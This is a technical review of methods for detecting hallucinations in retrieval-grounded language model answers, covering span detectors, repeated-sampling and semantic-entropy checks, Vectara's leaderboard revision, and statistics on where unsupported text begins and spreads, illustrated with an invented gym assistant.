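
*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from Vectara, describes FaithJudge, a method that adds other answers about the same source to the judge's prompt. People have marked the hallucinations in these answers, which helps show the judge where a new answer might go wrong. FaithBench suits this method because it has ten summaries of each passage, so the prompt can include nine labeled summaries when the judge assesses the tenth.

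The paper reports that the examples substantially improve automatic checking. A likely reason is that different models make mistakes on the same sentences. If three summaries of a passage mistakenly call the plaintiff the defendant, their labels show the judge what to look for in the fourth. The labels also show how the annotators decided doubtful cases, which a general instruction can't fully convey.

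The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) plots sensitivity against the number of examples in the prompt and marks the result for ten with an asterisk. With all ten, the judge also sees the human labels for the summary it is judging, so that result doesn't measure how well it would judge a new summary.

FaithJudge needs human-labeled answers for every source, so it works well for comparing models on a fixed set of documents. A live service retrieves a different combination of passages for almost every question, and most combinations have no labeled answers. An operator could still use the idea for a few heavily used documents. A gym, for example, could have people label twenty answers about its refund rule, and the judge could use those labels to check every later answer that draws on the rule. Someone would have to redo the labels whenever the rule changed.

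### Detectors that mark the words

When a checker only judges an answer as a whole, the reviewer still has to find the error. A span detector marks the words that the source doesn't support. In the gym's earlier answer about refunds, a good detector would mark only "30" and "paid within five working days".

LettuceDetect checks an answer by classifying each of its tokens as supported or unsupported. It takes the source, the question and the answer together as input, and joins neighboring unsupported tokens into spans. It doesn't need to split the answer into claims, and it runs on a small model. However, it gives no evidence from the source for each span.

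When RT4CHART rejects a claim, it marks the text that the claim came from, often a whole sentence, and quotes the part of the source that contradicts it, if there is one. Yu and colleagues scored RT4CHART and LettuceDetect by comparing the characters they marked with those marked by people. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART found 58.6% of the unsupported characters, and 39.9% of the characters it marked were correct. LettuceDetect found only 29.4%, but 72.7% of the characters it marked were correct. A reviewer who has to read every marked passage may prefer LettuceDetect, while one who needs to miss as few errors as possible may prefer RT4CHART.

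In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (August 2026), Yamada and Arase hide one word of the answer and use a small model to find the source word that best fits the gap. If the match is close, the source probably supports the hidden word; otherwise, the detector marks it as unsupported. A reviewer can also use the matching source word as evidence. For example, the detector matches "found" in "a firearm and three computers were found in her home" to "located" in a news report about a search.

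They tested it on 900 answers to questions and 900 news summaries from RAGTruth, and trained two other detectors on the same collection for comparison. The figures are percentages of characters.

| Detector | Questions: precision / sensitivity / F1 | Summaries: precision / sensitivity / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 66.9 / 62.1 / 64.4 | 60.2 / 35.5 / 44.6 |
| Evidence alignment | 40.9 / 82.7 / 54.8 | 42.8 / 38.0 / 40.3 |
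| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 45.0 / 35.6 / 39.8 | 64.1 / 37.9 / 47.6 |

Evidence alignment has the highest sensitivity on both tasks, but it is poor at finding contradictions. It found 76% of the characters in evident additions and 83% in subtle ones, but only 16% in evident contradictions and 18% in subtle ones. Additions match the source weakly because nothing there resembles them, whereas a contradiction usually repeats a source sentence with one word changed, so everything around that word matches. In one test answer, a pharmacists' association had "urged" certain laws that, according to the source, it opposed. The detector correctly paired the two words, but the match was so close that it classified "urged" as supported. In the gym example, it would probably catch the invented payment period and miss the change from 14 days to 30.

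The evidence was mostly useful for the faithful words. One of the two researchers examined 588 of these words by hand. The best match was the exact evidence for 188 of them and lay in the right or a relevant sentence for another 267, a total of 77%. The method is slow on long answers because it hides one token at a time and rereads the source for each, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model.

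### Code and tool output

Grounded models increasingly answer from sources other than prose. A programming assistant works from source files, error messages and the output of commands, and one wrong name in its answer can break a program. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, July 2026) extended LettuceDetect to this kind of material, using 74,285 examples built from code, tool output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. Half of the examples contain errors. Each example started as a correct answer. To add an error, a language model proposed a small change, such as a function name that doesn't exist, and a program applied it, so the exact position of every error was known.

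Their new detector, a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, had a span F1 of 0.689 over the whole test set. It scored 0.866 on software documentation, 0.719 on tool output and 0.602 on code. The older LettuceDetect scored 0.17 on code. Two large general-purpose judges, one with 550 billion parameters, reached at most 0.22. They marked far too much text, and only about 13% of the characters they marked were wrong.

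Checkers that judge whole answers did no better on code. About half of the test answers contained an error, so a checker that flagged everything would have a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of about 50%. MiniCheck had exactly those figures. HHEM flagged 86% of the faulty answers, but its precision of 50% implies that it also flagged about 87% of the correct ones. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 on this test, so a checker can get a seemingly good F1 without distinguishing faulty answers from correct ones.

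These checkers learned to detect whether the source contains what the answer states. A correct bug fix adds code that the source does not contain, and is supported by the user's request together with the existing program. Kovács and colleagues found that the judges mostly flagged correct new lines as unsupported. They also had to supply definitions of the functions that the correct answers used and descriptions of outside libraries, because otherwise no checker could have told a real function from an invented one. An operator who audits a programming assistant faces the same problem and may need to log more than the files the assistant received.

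The new detector leads partly because it was trained on artificial errors like those in the test. On RAGTruth, where people marked errors that models made while writing normally, its span F1 was 0.574, lower than on any of the five artificial sources.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Most checkers do well on answers with obvious errors, such as an invented name, so their scores depend heavily on how many of these easy answers a test contains. A checker that is right on 95% of easy answers and 55% of hard ones would score 91% on a test where 90% of the answers are easy, but 67% on a test where 30% are easy.

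FaithBench is one of the harder benchmarks by design, because it favors passages on which checkers disagreed. When two checkers give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one of them is right. On a set made up only of such summaries, their accuracies add up to 100%, so they can't both score above 50%, however accurate they are on other summaries.

A detector's sensitivity also depends on the mix of errors. Evidence alignment found 83% of the unsupported characters in answers to questions, where contradictions made up only 7.5% of those characters. In the summaries, contradictions made up 34%. If the answers to questions had contained that many contradictions, and the detector had found the same share of each kind of error, its sensitivity would have fallen to about 63%.

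Detection rates also depend on the kind of task. RT4CHART caught 98% of the unfaithful business descriptions in RAGTruth-Enhance but only 83% of the unfaithful summaries. RAGTruth++ has no business descriptions, which may be one reason why all but one of the checkers that Yu and colleagues tested on both collections had lower sensitivity on RAGTruth++.

The invented assistant's daily sample of 100 answers contains two unfaithful ones on average. A checker with a sensitivity of 80% would flag an average of 1.6 of them a day. With the 27% sensitivity that HHEM had on RAGTruth++, it would flag about one every two days. The operator would then need to check about three times as many answers to find the same number of unfaithful ones, and would only learn this by testing the checker on the assistant's own answers.

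### What happened when Vectara changed its articles

Vectara runs a public leaderboard that compares language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Each model summarizes the same articles, HHEM scores the summaries, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count as errors, so a model that declines difficult articles could get a lower hallucination rate. Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized, which shows how often it declined.

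The original board used about 1,000 articles. More than half came from two older research collections, and the median passage was only 184 words long, according to Bao and colleagues. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that many leading models had rates below 5% by December 2024. Llama 3.3 70B was at 4.0% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was at 5.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 articles. Vectara concluded that the board no longer separated the best models, so it replaced the articles.

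The new set has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a hardware manual that explains which pins control how a device starts. Vectara retested many of the old board's models and found much higher hallucination rates. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. All of these models have since had successors, and Vectara was still updating the board in May 2026, according to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*.

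Harder articles are not the only possible cause of the rise, because Vectara also changed the prompt and the checker. The new prompt forbids models to infer anything and limits summaries to 20% of the article's length. DEV.co gives the new checker's version as HHEM-2.3, and the old board used earlier versions. The best evidence that the articles matter comes from the new board, which uses the same prompt and checker for every article. Its rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher for longer articles.

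HHEM may make more mistakes on long, technical text, which would weaken even this comparison. A checker with a false-positive rate of 5% would give a flawless model a hallucination rate of 5%. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged 5% of them, but it could have done so for models that write differently. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's results.

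Rates also change with the checker and the documents. FaithJudge's leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries. On that leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 6.3%, GPT-4o 15.9% and Llama 3.3 70B 16.4%. Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 4.0% on Vectara's original board.

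## Asking the same question several times

Repeated sampling looks for unsupported claims by comparing a model's answers with each other instead of with the source. A detail should stay the same across answers if the model reads it from a passage, and vary if the model invents it. Suppose the gym's assistant answers the refund question ten times. The 14-day limit should appear each time because it is in the rules. The payment period isn't in the rules, so one answer may give five working days, another may give ten days, and a third may not mention payment.

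### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, developed the idea for models that answer from memory and don't show users their token probabilities. The model first writes the answer to be checked at temperature 0. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at 0 it avoids them. The model then writes N more answers to the same question at temperature 1. A second model compares each sentence of the first answer with each extra answer. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability that the extra answer contradicts the sentence. In another, a language model judges whether the extra answer supports the sentence, and "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the extra answers:

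score(sentence i) = (1/N) × sum over n of x(i, n)

Here x(i, n) is the result for sentence i and extra answer n. If 3 of 20 extra answers support a sentence and 17 don't, the sentence scores 17/20, or 0.85.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people. With 20 extra answers, the yes-or-no version's passage scores correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of accuracy, compared with at most 0.58 for GPT-3's own token probabilities. Four extra answers did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.76.

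Another of their tests is more relevant to grounded models. They replaced the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, and the correlation rose to 0.86. The entailment version also improved, from 0.74 to 0.79, but cruder ways of comparing texts improved little or got worse. With a good comparison method, one reference text was more useful than 20 extra answers. Manakul and colleagues pointed out that nobody has a reference text for every question, but a grounded model always has one.

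### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set out the steps. The first answer starts a group. An entailment model compares each later answer with one representative of each existing group, and the answer joins a group only if the two entail each other. Otherwise it starts a new group. If p is a group's share of the answers, the semantic entropy is

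H = −sum of p log p

Suppose the gym's assistant says how long members have to cancel, and seven of ten answers give 14 days, two give 30 days and one gives 10 days. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Li and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which would give 1.16 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten that all differ in meaning have the maximum, 2.30 nats. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum, which turns 0.80 into 0.35.

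Semantic entropy gives one score to the question, so the seven faithful answers and the three unfaithful ones all get 0.80. SelfCheckGPT scores individual answers. If every comparison is correct, an answer of 14 days conflicts with three of the other nine and scores 0.33, while an answer of 30 days conflicts with eight and scores 0.89.

### How many draws reveal an error

Suppose that an error appears in a share q of the draws, always in the same form, and that the other draws are all correct. If the draws are independent, the chance that k of them do not all agree is

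1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ

For an error in 30% of draws, two draws disagree 42% of the time and five draws about 83% of the time.

| Share of draws with the error | 2 draws | 5 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 30% | 42% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last rows are the most worrying for an audit. An error in 99% of draws reaches nearly every user who asks the question, but a set of ten draws will include a different answer only about one time in ten. Even when the draws disagree, the faithful answer may be in the minority. If an error appears in 90% of draws, SelfCheckGPT would give it an average inconsistency score of 0.1 and the correct detail 0.9.

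### Whether disagreement means invention

The argument for repeated sampling assumes that details a model invents vary from one answer to the next, while details it reads from a passage stay the same. If both assumptions were true, disagreement between answers would be a sign of invention.

The first premise holds only for some errors. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, which are hallucinations that are arbitrary and so tend to vary between samples. It also mentions probes of the model's internal state as a substitute that needs less computation. Li and colleagues sampled ten answers from a small Llama 3 model for each question in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

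In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at errors to which models had given an average token probability of at least 95%. In models tuned to follow instructions, these confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of all errors, but 68.4% of them came back as the same wrong name when the researchers drew ten more answers. Huang and colleagues also found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.78 before tuning and only 0.51 after it. The 0.51 looks unusually low compared with the 0.66 to 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured on three other tuned models.

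Huang and colleagues' models answered from memory. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that giving a model any passage, even an irrelevant one, makes its answers more alike. One of their measures is roughly a count of the different meanings among ten answers. For Mistral 7B on one set of questions, it was 4.18 without a passage and 1.08 with an irrelevant passage, as low as with a relevant one. For Llama 2, on questions that the model got right from memory but wrong with passages from a standard keyword search, the measure fell from 2.59 without passages to 1.45 with them. The model was therefore more consistent when it was wrong. Some of this agreement may come from refusals, which the study counted as wrong answers.

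A grounded model can also misread a passage the same way every time. Suppose the gym's assistant always takes "within 14 days of joining" to mean 14 days from the first visit. All ten answers agree, so the semantic entropy is 0, but all ten are unfaithful. A checker that compares the answers with the rules might catch the error.

The second premise is sounder for short answers than for long ones. With a relevant passage, the average number of distinct meanings among Llama 2's answers fell from 4.25 to 1.17. In longer answers, the model also chooses which details to mention. "You can get a refund within 14 days" and "You can get a refund within 14 days if you cancel in writing" don't entail each other, because only the second contains the condition. Semantic entropy therefore puts them in different groups, even though the model invented nothing. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic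 Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, identify unstable grouping of answers of different lengths as a weakness of such methods. Conflicting passages also cause disagreement. If the retriever returns both the current rules and the old help page, some sampled answers will say 14 days and others 30, although both figures come from the retrieved text.

These methods therefore measure consistency, which is only loosely related to correctness. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested this with several detectors and 16 models. The detectors' scores were a much better guide to whether an answer stayed the same under different prompts than to whether it was correct.

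Researchers have tried to make consistent errors vary. Tong and colleagues reword the question, and *SAC3* (2023) also compares the answer with those of a second model. Rewording is unlikely to help if the passage is easy to misread. A second model may read the passage correctly, but an operator who pays for one could have it check the answer against the source instead.

Li and colleagues instead trained the answering model to vary its wording, hoping that its errors would then vary in meaning. With one Qwen model, the AUC of semantic entropy on trivia questions rose from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary training on the same task raised it to 0.803, so training for varied wording accounts for only about a third of the gain.

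### Results with retrieved passages

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on many kinds of task, including RAGTruth. They drew five answers per question for the repeated-sampling methods, and a language model labeled the answers as correct or hallucinated. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer's own tokens were, needs no extra answers. The AUCs on RAGTruth were:

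| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Sampling extra answers worked no better than perplexity, which an operator can record while the model writes if the token probabilities are available. Semantic entropy did worst on all four models, probably because long answers rarely entail each other in both directions.

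Asking the same question several times works better when the answers are short. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave three models five retrieved passages per question and measured AUCs of 0.57 to 0.79 for detecting wrong answers this way. On questions about things that don't exist, which a grounded model should decline to answer, the AUCs were 0.58 to 0.61. They also trained a small model to predict whether a passage would lead to a correct answer. It reached 0.80 to 0.82 on the same questions without sampling extra answers.

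Adding a check against the source helps. Soudani and colleagues adjusted the semantic entropy of Llama 2's answers with MiniCheck, one of the small trained classifiers described earlier. On three sets of questions, the AUC rose from 0.64–0.73 to 0.72–0.80. After tuning the adjustment, they gave 90% of the weight to MiniCheck's verdict on whether the passages supported the answer.

The two kinds of evidence can also complement each other. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) first estimate whether a claim is faithful, then use different measures for faithful and unfaithful claims. For short answers that agree with the passages, they use semantic entropy, because a model may pick the wrong name from a passage that contains several. A checker that is given only the claim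 and the source can miss this error. However, they aim to detect factual errors, so they don't count a true claim that goes beyond the passages as a hallucination.

### Answer length as a detector

*The Illusion of Progress*, a re-evaluation from August 2025, compared these detectors with a much simpler signal, the length of the answer. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), two models answered short questions from memory, and a language model judged whether they were right. Wrong answers tended to be longer. The AUCs, averaged over three sets of questions, were:

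| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore, which compares internal states across draws | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

On Mistral, the length of a single answer did as well as EigenScore and better than perplexity. Semantic entropy did slightly better than length on both models, but it was correlated with length (0.44 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral), so part of its success may come from length.

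Earlier tests had made detectors look better than they were. Many counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with the reference answer, a rule that marks long answers wrong even when they are right. On one set of questions, perplexity's AUC for Mistral was 0.852 under that rule and 0.584 when a language model judged the answers. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

Counting words is free, so an operator should expect any paid detector to outperform word count on the service's own answers. However, length can't show where an error is, and a grounded model may give a long answer because its source is long.

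### The cost, and when it is worth paying

Sampling five extra answers takes more reading and writing than checking the original answer once against its source. If the source has 2,000 tokens and the answer has 200, the model reads 10,000 tokens of source and writes 1,000 tokens to produce the extra answers, before any comparisons. One check against the source reads about 2,200 tokens and writes a short verdict. If the answer has eight sentences, SelfCheckGPT makes 40 comparisons, while a checker that reads the whole source at once makes eight. An operator who runs the model can save some of the reading by generating the answers in one batch, as Li, Dai and Li did with nine answers. Sampling also requires the logged passages and the same version of the model, which may no longer be available for an answer from months ago.

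Repeated sampling can still help choose which answers people should review. The invented assistant gives 200 unfaithful answers among 10,000 a day. If reviewers can read 100 answers a day, a random 100 will contain two unfaithful ones on average. If the operator instead uses a detector with an AUC of 0.70 to pick the 100 answers with the most disagreement, the batch will contain about 11, assuming the scores of faithful and unfaithful answers follow bell curves of equal width. But this requires generating 50,000 extra answers a day. The invented checker would flag 650 of the 10,000 answers, and a random 100 of those would contain about 25 unfaithful ones.

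So the source check is the better filter wherever a checker works well. Repeated sampling is more attractive for short answers from a cheap model, or for material such as code, on which several checkers did little better than guessing. It can also reveal conflicting passages. With either method, the reviewers' batch is not a random sample, so an operator who read its 11 unfaithful answers as an 11% error rate would overestimate the true rate by a factor of more than five.

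A signal from the original answer may be enough to choose the batch. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) measured token entropy in 2,000 answers generated from retrieved passages. Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Of the low-entropy answers, 94% were grounded in the passages, while 72% of the high-entropy answers contained hallucinations. In a manual review of 100 high-entropy failures, the retriever had caused 67 by ranking first a passage that was on topic but contradicted the facts. Checking high-entropy answers can therefore help an operator find faults in the document search as well as in the model.

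## Where in an answer unsupported text begins

In the gym assistant's answer about refunds, the unsupported words are the ones in bold:

"Yes. Cancel in writing within **30** days of joining and you will receive a full refund, **paid within five working days**."

A span is an unbroken run of unsupported tokens. If every word is one token, this answer has 21 tokens and two spans, one of a single token and one of five. The onset is the answer's first unsupported token, here the sixth, "30". An answer has only one onset, so "paid", the first token of the second span, is not an onset. The onset's exact position depends on the annotator. Someone who marked "within 30 days" would put the onset one token earlier and make the first span three tokens long instead of one.

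### How often spans start and how long they last

Itkin models an answer as a sequence that switches between two states, supported and unsupported. The chance that the next token is unsupported depends only on the state of the current one. Itkin estimated the probabilities by counting pairs of neighboring tokens in RAGTruth's training answers, which contain about 1.98 million tokens. An unsupported token followed a supported one with probability p ≈ 0.0044 and followed another unsupported one with probability q ≈ 0.907.

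A span therefore ends after each token with probability 1 − q. The chance that it lasts exactly k tokens is qᵏ⁻¹(1 − q), and its mean length is

1/(1 − q) = 1/0.093 ≈ 11 tokens

A few long spans raise the mean, so the median length is probably no more than seven or eight tokens. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) reports similar medians, of six to eight tokens, for four models in the same collection.

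An answer of 120 tokens stays faithful only if none of its tokens starts a span. The chance that it contains an onset is

1 − (1 − p)¹²⁰ = 1 − 0.9956¹²⁰ ≈ 0.41

In RAGTruth's test answers, which average about 126 tokens, 943 of 2,700 (35%) had at least one unsupported span. The prediction is too high partly because the test answers have fewer unsupported spans than the ones Itkin used for the estimate. Across all RAGTruth answers, 43.1% have such a span, so the share among the training answers must be about 45%.

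Errors also cluster, which the model does not account for. For Llama 2 7B, Snel and Oh counted 1,832 unfaithful spans in 2,145 answers. If the spans had fallen at random, about 57% of the answers would have had at least one, but only 47% did. Of the 1,012 unfaithful answers, 460 had a second span. Some of the clustering comes from the mix of tasks, because business descriptions contain more errors than answers to questions do.

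Itkin also let the probabilities depend on the previous two, three or four tokens. Each extra token improved the fit by less than 0.35%, so a span that has run for 20 tokens is about as likely to end as one that has just begun. The probabilities do depend on the unit. A companion paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026), counts in words instead of tokens and reports 0.006 and 0.902 for the same two probabilities.

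The model also assumes that the risk of a new span is the same at the start of an answer as at the end. That may be roughly true of 120-token answers, but studies of longer ones cast doubt on it.

### Why the first unsupported token stands out

Snel and Oh asked whether a model's uncertainty can reveal unsupported tokens. RAGTruth contains the text of each answer but not the token probabilities, so they recovered these by running the answers through the models again. This limited them to the four models with public weights, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They grouped the unsupported tokens by their position in the unsupported span and compared each group with supported tokens.

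Entropy gave an AUC close to 0.8 on all four models for the first token of a span, but for later tokens the AUC was only slightly above 0.5, so the scores were almost useless there.

An AUC of 0.8 still means many false alarms, because so few tokens start an unsupported span. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of these first tokens also flags about 12% of supported tokens, or about 14 in a faithful answer of 120 tokens. The result also varied widely between answers, so a threshold that works on one may fail on another.

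A similar pattern appears in newer work on models that reason about images. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) reports that entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the first erroneous token, then fell sharply at the next token. At random points in correct answers, the average rise was 0.012.

The likely reason is that a model calculates each token's probability from everything already written, including its own errors. In the gym's answer, after "a full refund", the model could end the sentence, mention a form or give a payment period, so the probability is spread over many tokens. After "paid within five working", the word "days" is almost certain because it fits the sentence, so its high probability is no evidence that the source supports it. A span can also contain a second uncertain point, such as the choice of "five", which may explain some of the variation between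 answers.

A detector can compensate for the weak signal in later tokens by using their neighbors. In the companion paper, Itkin computed 33 measurements for each word, including its overlap with the source, entailment scores and its probability under a small outside model. Classifying each word separately gave an AUC of 0.730 with a simple classifier and 0.765 with a larger network. A network of about the same size as the larger one, which processed the words as a sequence in both directions, reached 0.840. Because this detector needs the words that come after each one, it suits an audit of stored answers better than a live check.

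*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) detects unsupported text by measuring how strongly the retrieved documents influence each token, directly or through earlier tokens, rather than by relying on the model's confidence. It then smooths the results, since unsupported tokens tend to come in runs.

### Whether one error leads to another

When a sentence starts with an unsupported claim, the claim usually continues to the end of the sentence, but it is less clear whether the error makes later claims worse.

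In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) tested how easily a small model can be pushed from a right answer to a wrong one and back. Akarlar drew 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 27 prompts produced at least two right and two wrong answers. For "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", 3 completions were right (Naypyidaw) and 17 were wrong (such as Yangon). Akarlar then copied the model's internal state at one layer from a wrong completion into a right one. At the most sensitive layer, this made the answer wrong in 87.5% of trials. Copying from a right completion into a wrong one corrected the answer in at most 33.3% of trials.

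This suggests that a model can make an error more easily than it can recover from one. But each figure is the best of 28 layers, with only 24 trials per layer, and the averages over all layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. The prompts also already favored wrong answers, which may explain part of the difference. Drawing another completion gave a right answer only 10.4% of the time. The model had no source documents, so a grounded model might recover more often.

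In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) studied complete answers from three models, including the newer GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-27B. They chose 111 answers to obscure factual questions, each containing a wrong fact followed by claims that built on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

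Sadi and colleagues also inserted a different wrong fact, and found that whether the inserted fact was true made no detectable difference to later errors. On the 97 answers where the model continued in both cases, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. This weakens the apparent evidence that one error leads to more. When asked directly, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly, so they mostly could not have stated the correct fact even without the original error.

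The choice of answers may explain much of the fall. Sadi and colleagues selected answers in which further claims had followed the first error, so almost any new continuation would probably have had fewer errors. Sampling a new continuation after the original wrong fact would have shown how much of the fall this selection caused.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that errors spread little from one claim to the next. They had GPT-4o write biographies from memory and checked each fact against Wikipedia and search results. An error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no measurable effect on the facts after it. They also put a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, in the first sentence and let the model continue. In the remaining sentences, 91.2% of the facts were correct,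 compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence.

These results are compatible. Itkin's 0.907 is high largely because one unsupported claim takes several tokens to write, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared separate facts. Also, little else in a biography depends on the exact birth date. If the gym's assistant wrongly says that a student can get a refund, its instructions for claiming the refund will probably be wrong too, but the opening hours it gives may still be right.

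In long tasks, an early error has more chances to cause later ones. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces errors through AI agents that search for material and write reports in many steps. In the Google Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the early stage. An open-source agent had fewer early errors of this kind, but over 40% of all its errors came late.

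### Whether long answers get worse toward the end

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied where errors fall in four models' summaries of Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The models wrote a short summary of each article, with a target of 100 to 200 words, and a long one of up to 30% of the article's length. For a 3,000-token article, the target for the long summary was 600 to 750 words.

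Yang and colleagues split every summary into small facts and had HHEM, Vectara's checker, compare each fact with every sentence of the source. A fact kept its highest score. They then cut the summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each. Their measure of decline is the average of the first four parts minus the last. For Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 3,000-token articles, the calculation is

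(0.71 + 0.72 + 0.72 + 0.74)/4 − 0.62 = 0.7225 − 0.62 = 0.1025

or a drop of about 10 points. These figures come from the paper's appendix, because the main text prints GPT-4o mini's figures under Llama's name. The last two columns below average the drop over all eight article lengths.

| Model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Drop | Average drop, long | Average drop, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
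| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

Mistral is an exception only for long summaries. Its short summaries got worse at the end for seven of the eight article lengths. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is more severe in long summaries, but by their measure this is true only of Llama and Qwen. Llama's long summaries of scientific papers and government reports also scored lower in the last part than they averaged over the first four, at every length.

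The checker could account for part of the drop, because the end of a summary often combines several points and HHEM was given only one source sentence at a time. To test whether endings score badly in general, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. Those scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while the scores for Llama's summaries fell below 0.6 at the end. This makes the checker a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the human summaries in that collection are lists of highlights and rarely end with a general conclusion.

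Yang and colleagues suggest that the model gradually relies less on the source as it writes. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences another. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence of the summary were almost four times those for the first or middle sentence, while in Mistral all three were similar. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama increasingly relies on its own text. A comparison of two models can't establish the cause, and Zhao and colleagues found no such effect in GPT-4o, where a section about a person's career was equally accurate whether about 100 or 400 words came before it.

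Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy in the long answers they studied to a lack of reliable facts. GPT-4o's biographies were 94.5% correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500, and accuracy was higher when the model split the same number of words between two topics. This explanation is less obvious for summaries, since a long article still contains plenty of unused facts.

Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on Llama. The best was to summarize the article in chunks of 2,048 tokens and merge the results, which cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.0 and raised the last part's score from 0.64 to 0.75. A faster form of attention reduced the drop to 7.0, and a model trained to write long texts reduced it to 6.5. A decoding method meant to keep the model closer to its source increased the drop to 15.8 because it improved the first four parts but left the last at 0.64.

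Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, had already found that when five models summarized several documents, errors were more likely toward the end of the summary. All of this work used models that are now old, and most of the models Yang and colleagues used were small. Newer work on other tasks shows a different pattern. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* examined 270 attempts by models to reason about images and found that the erroneous spans were concentrated in the first 20% of the text.

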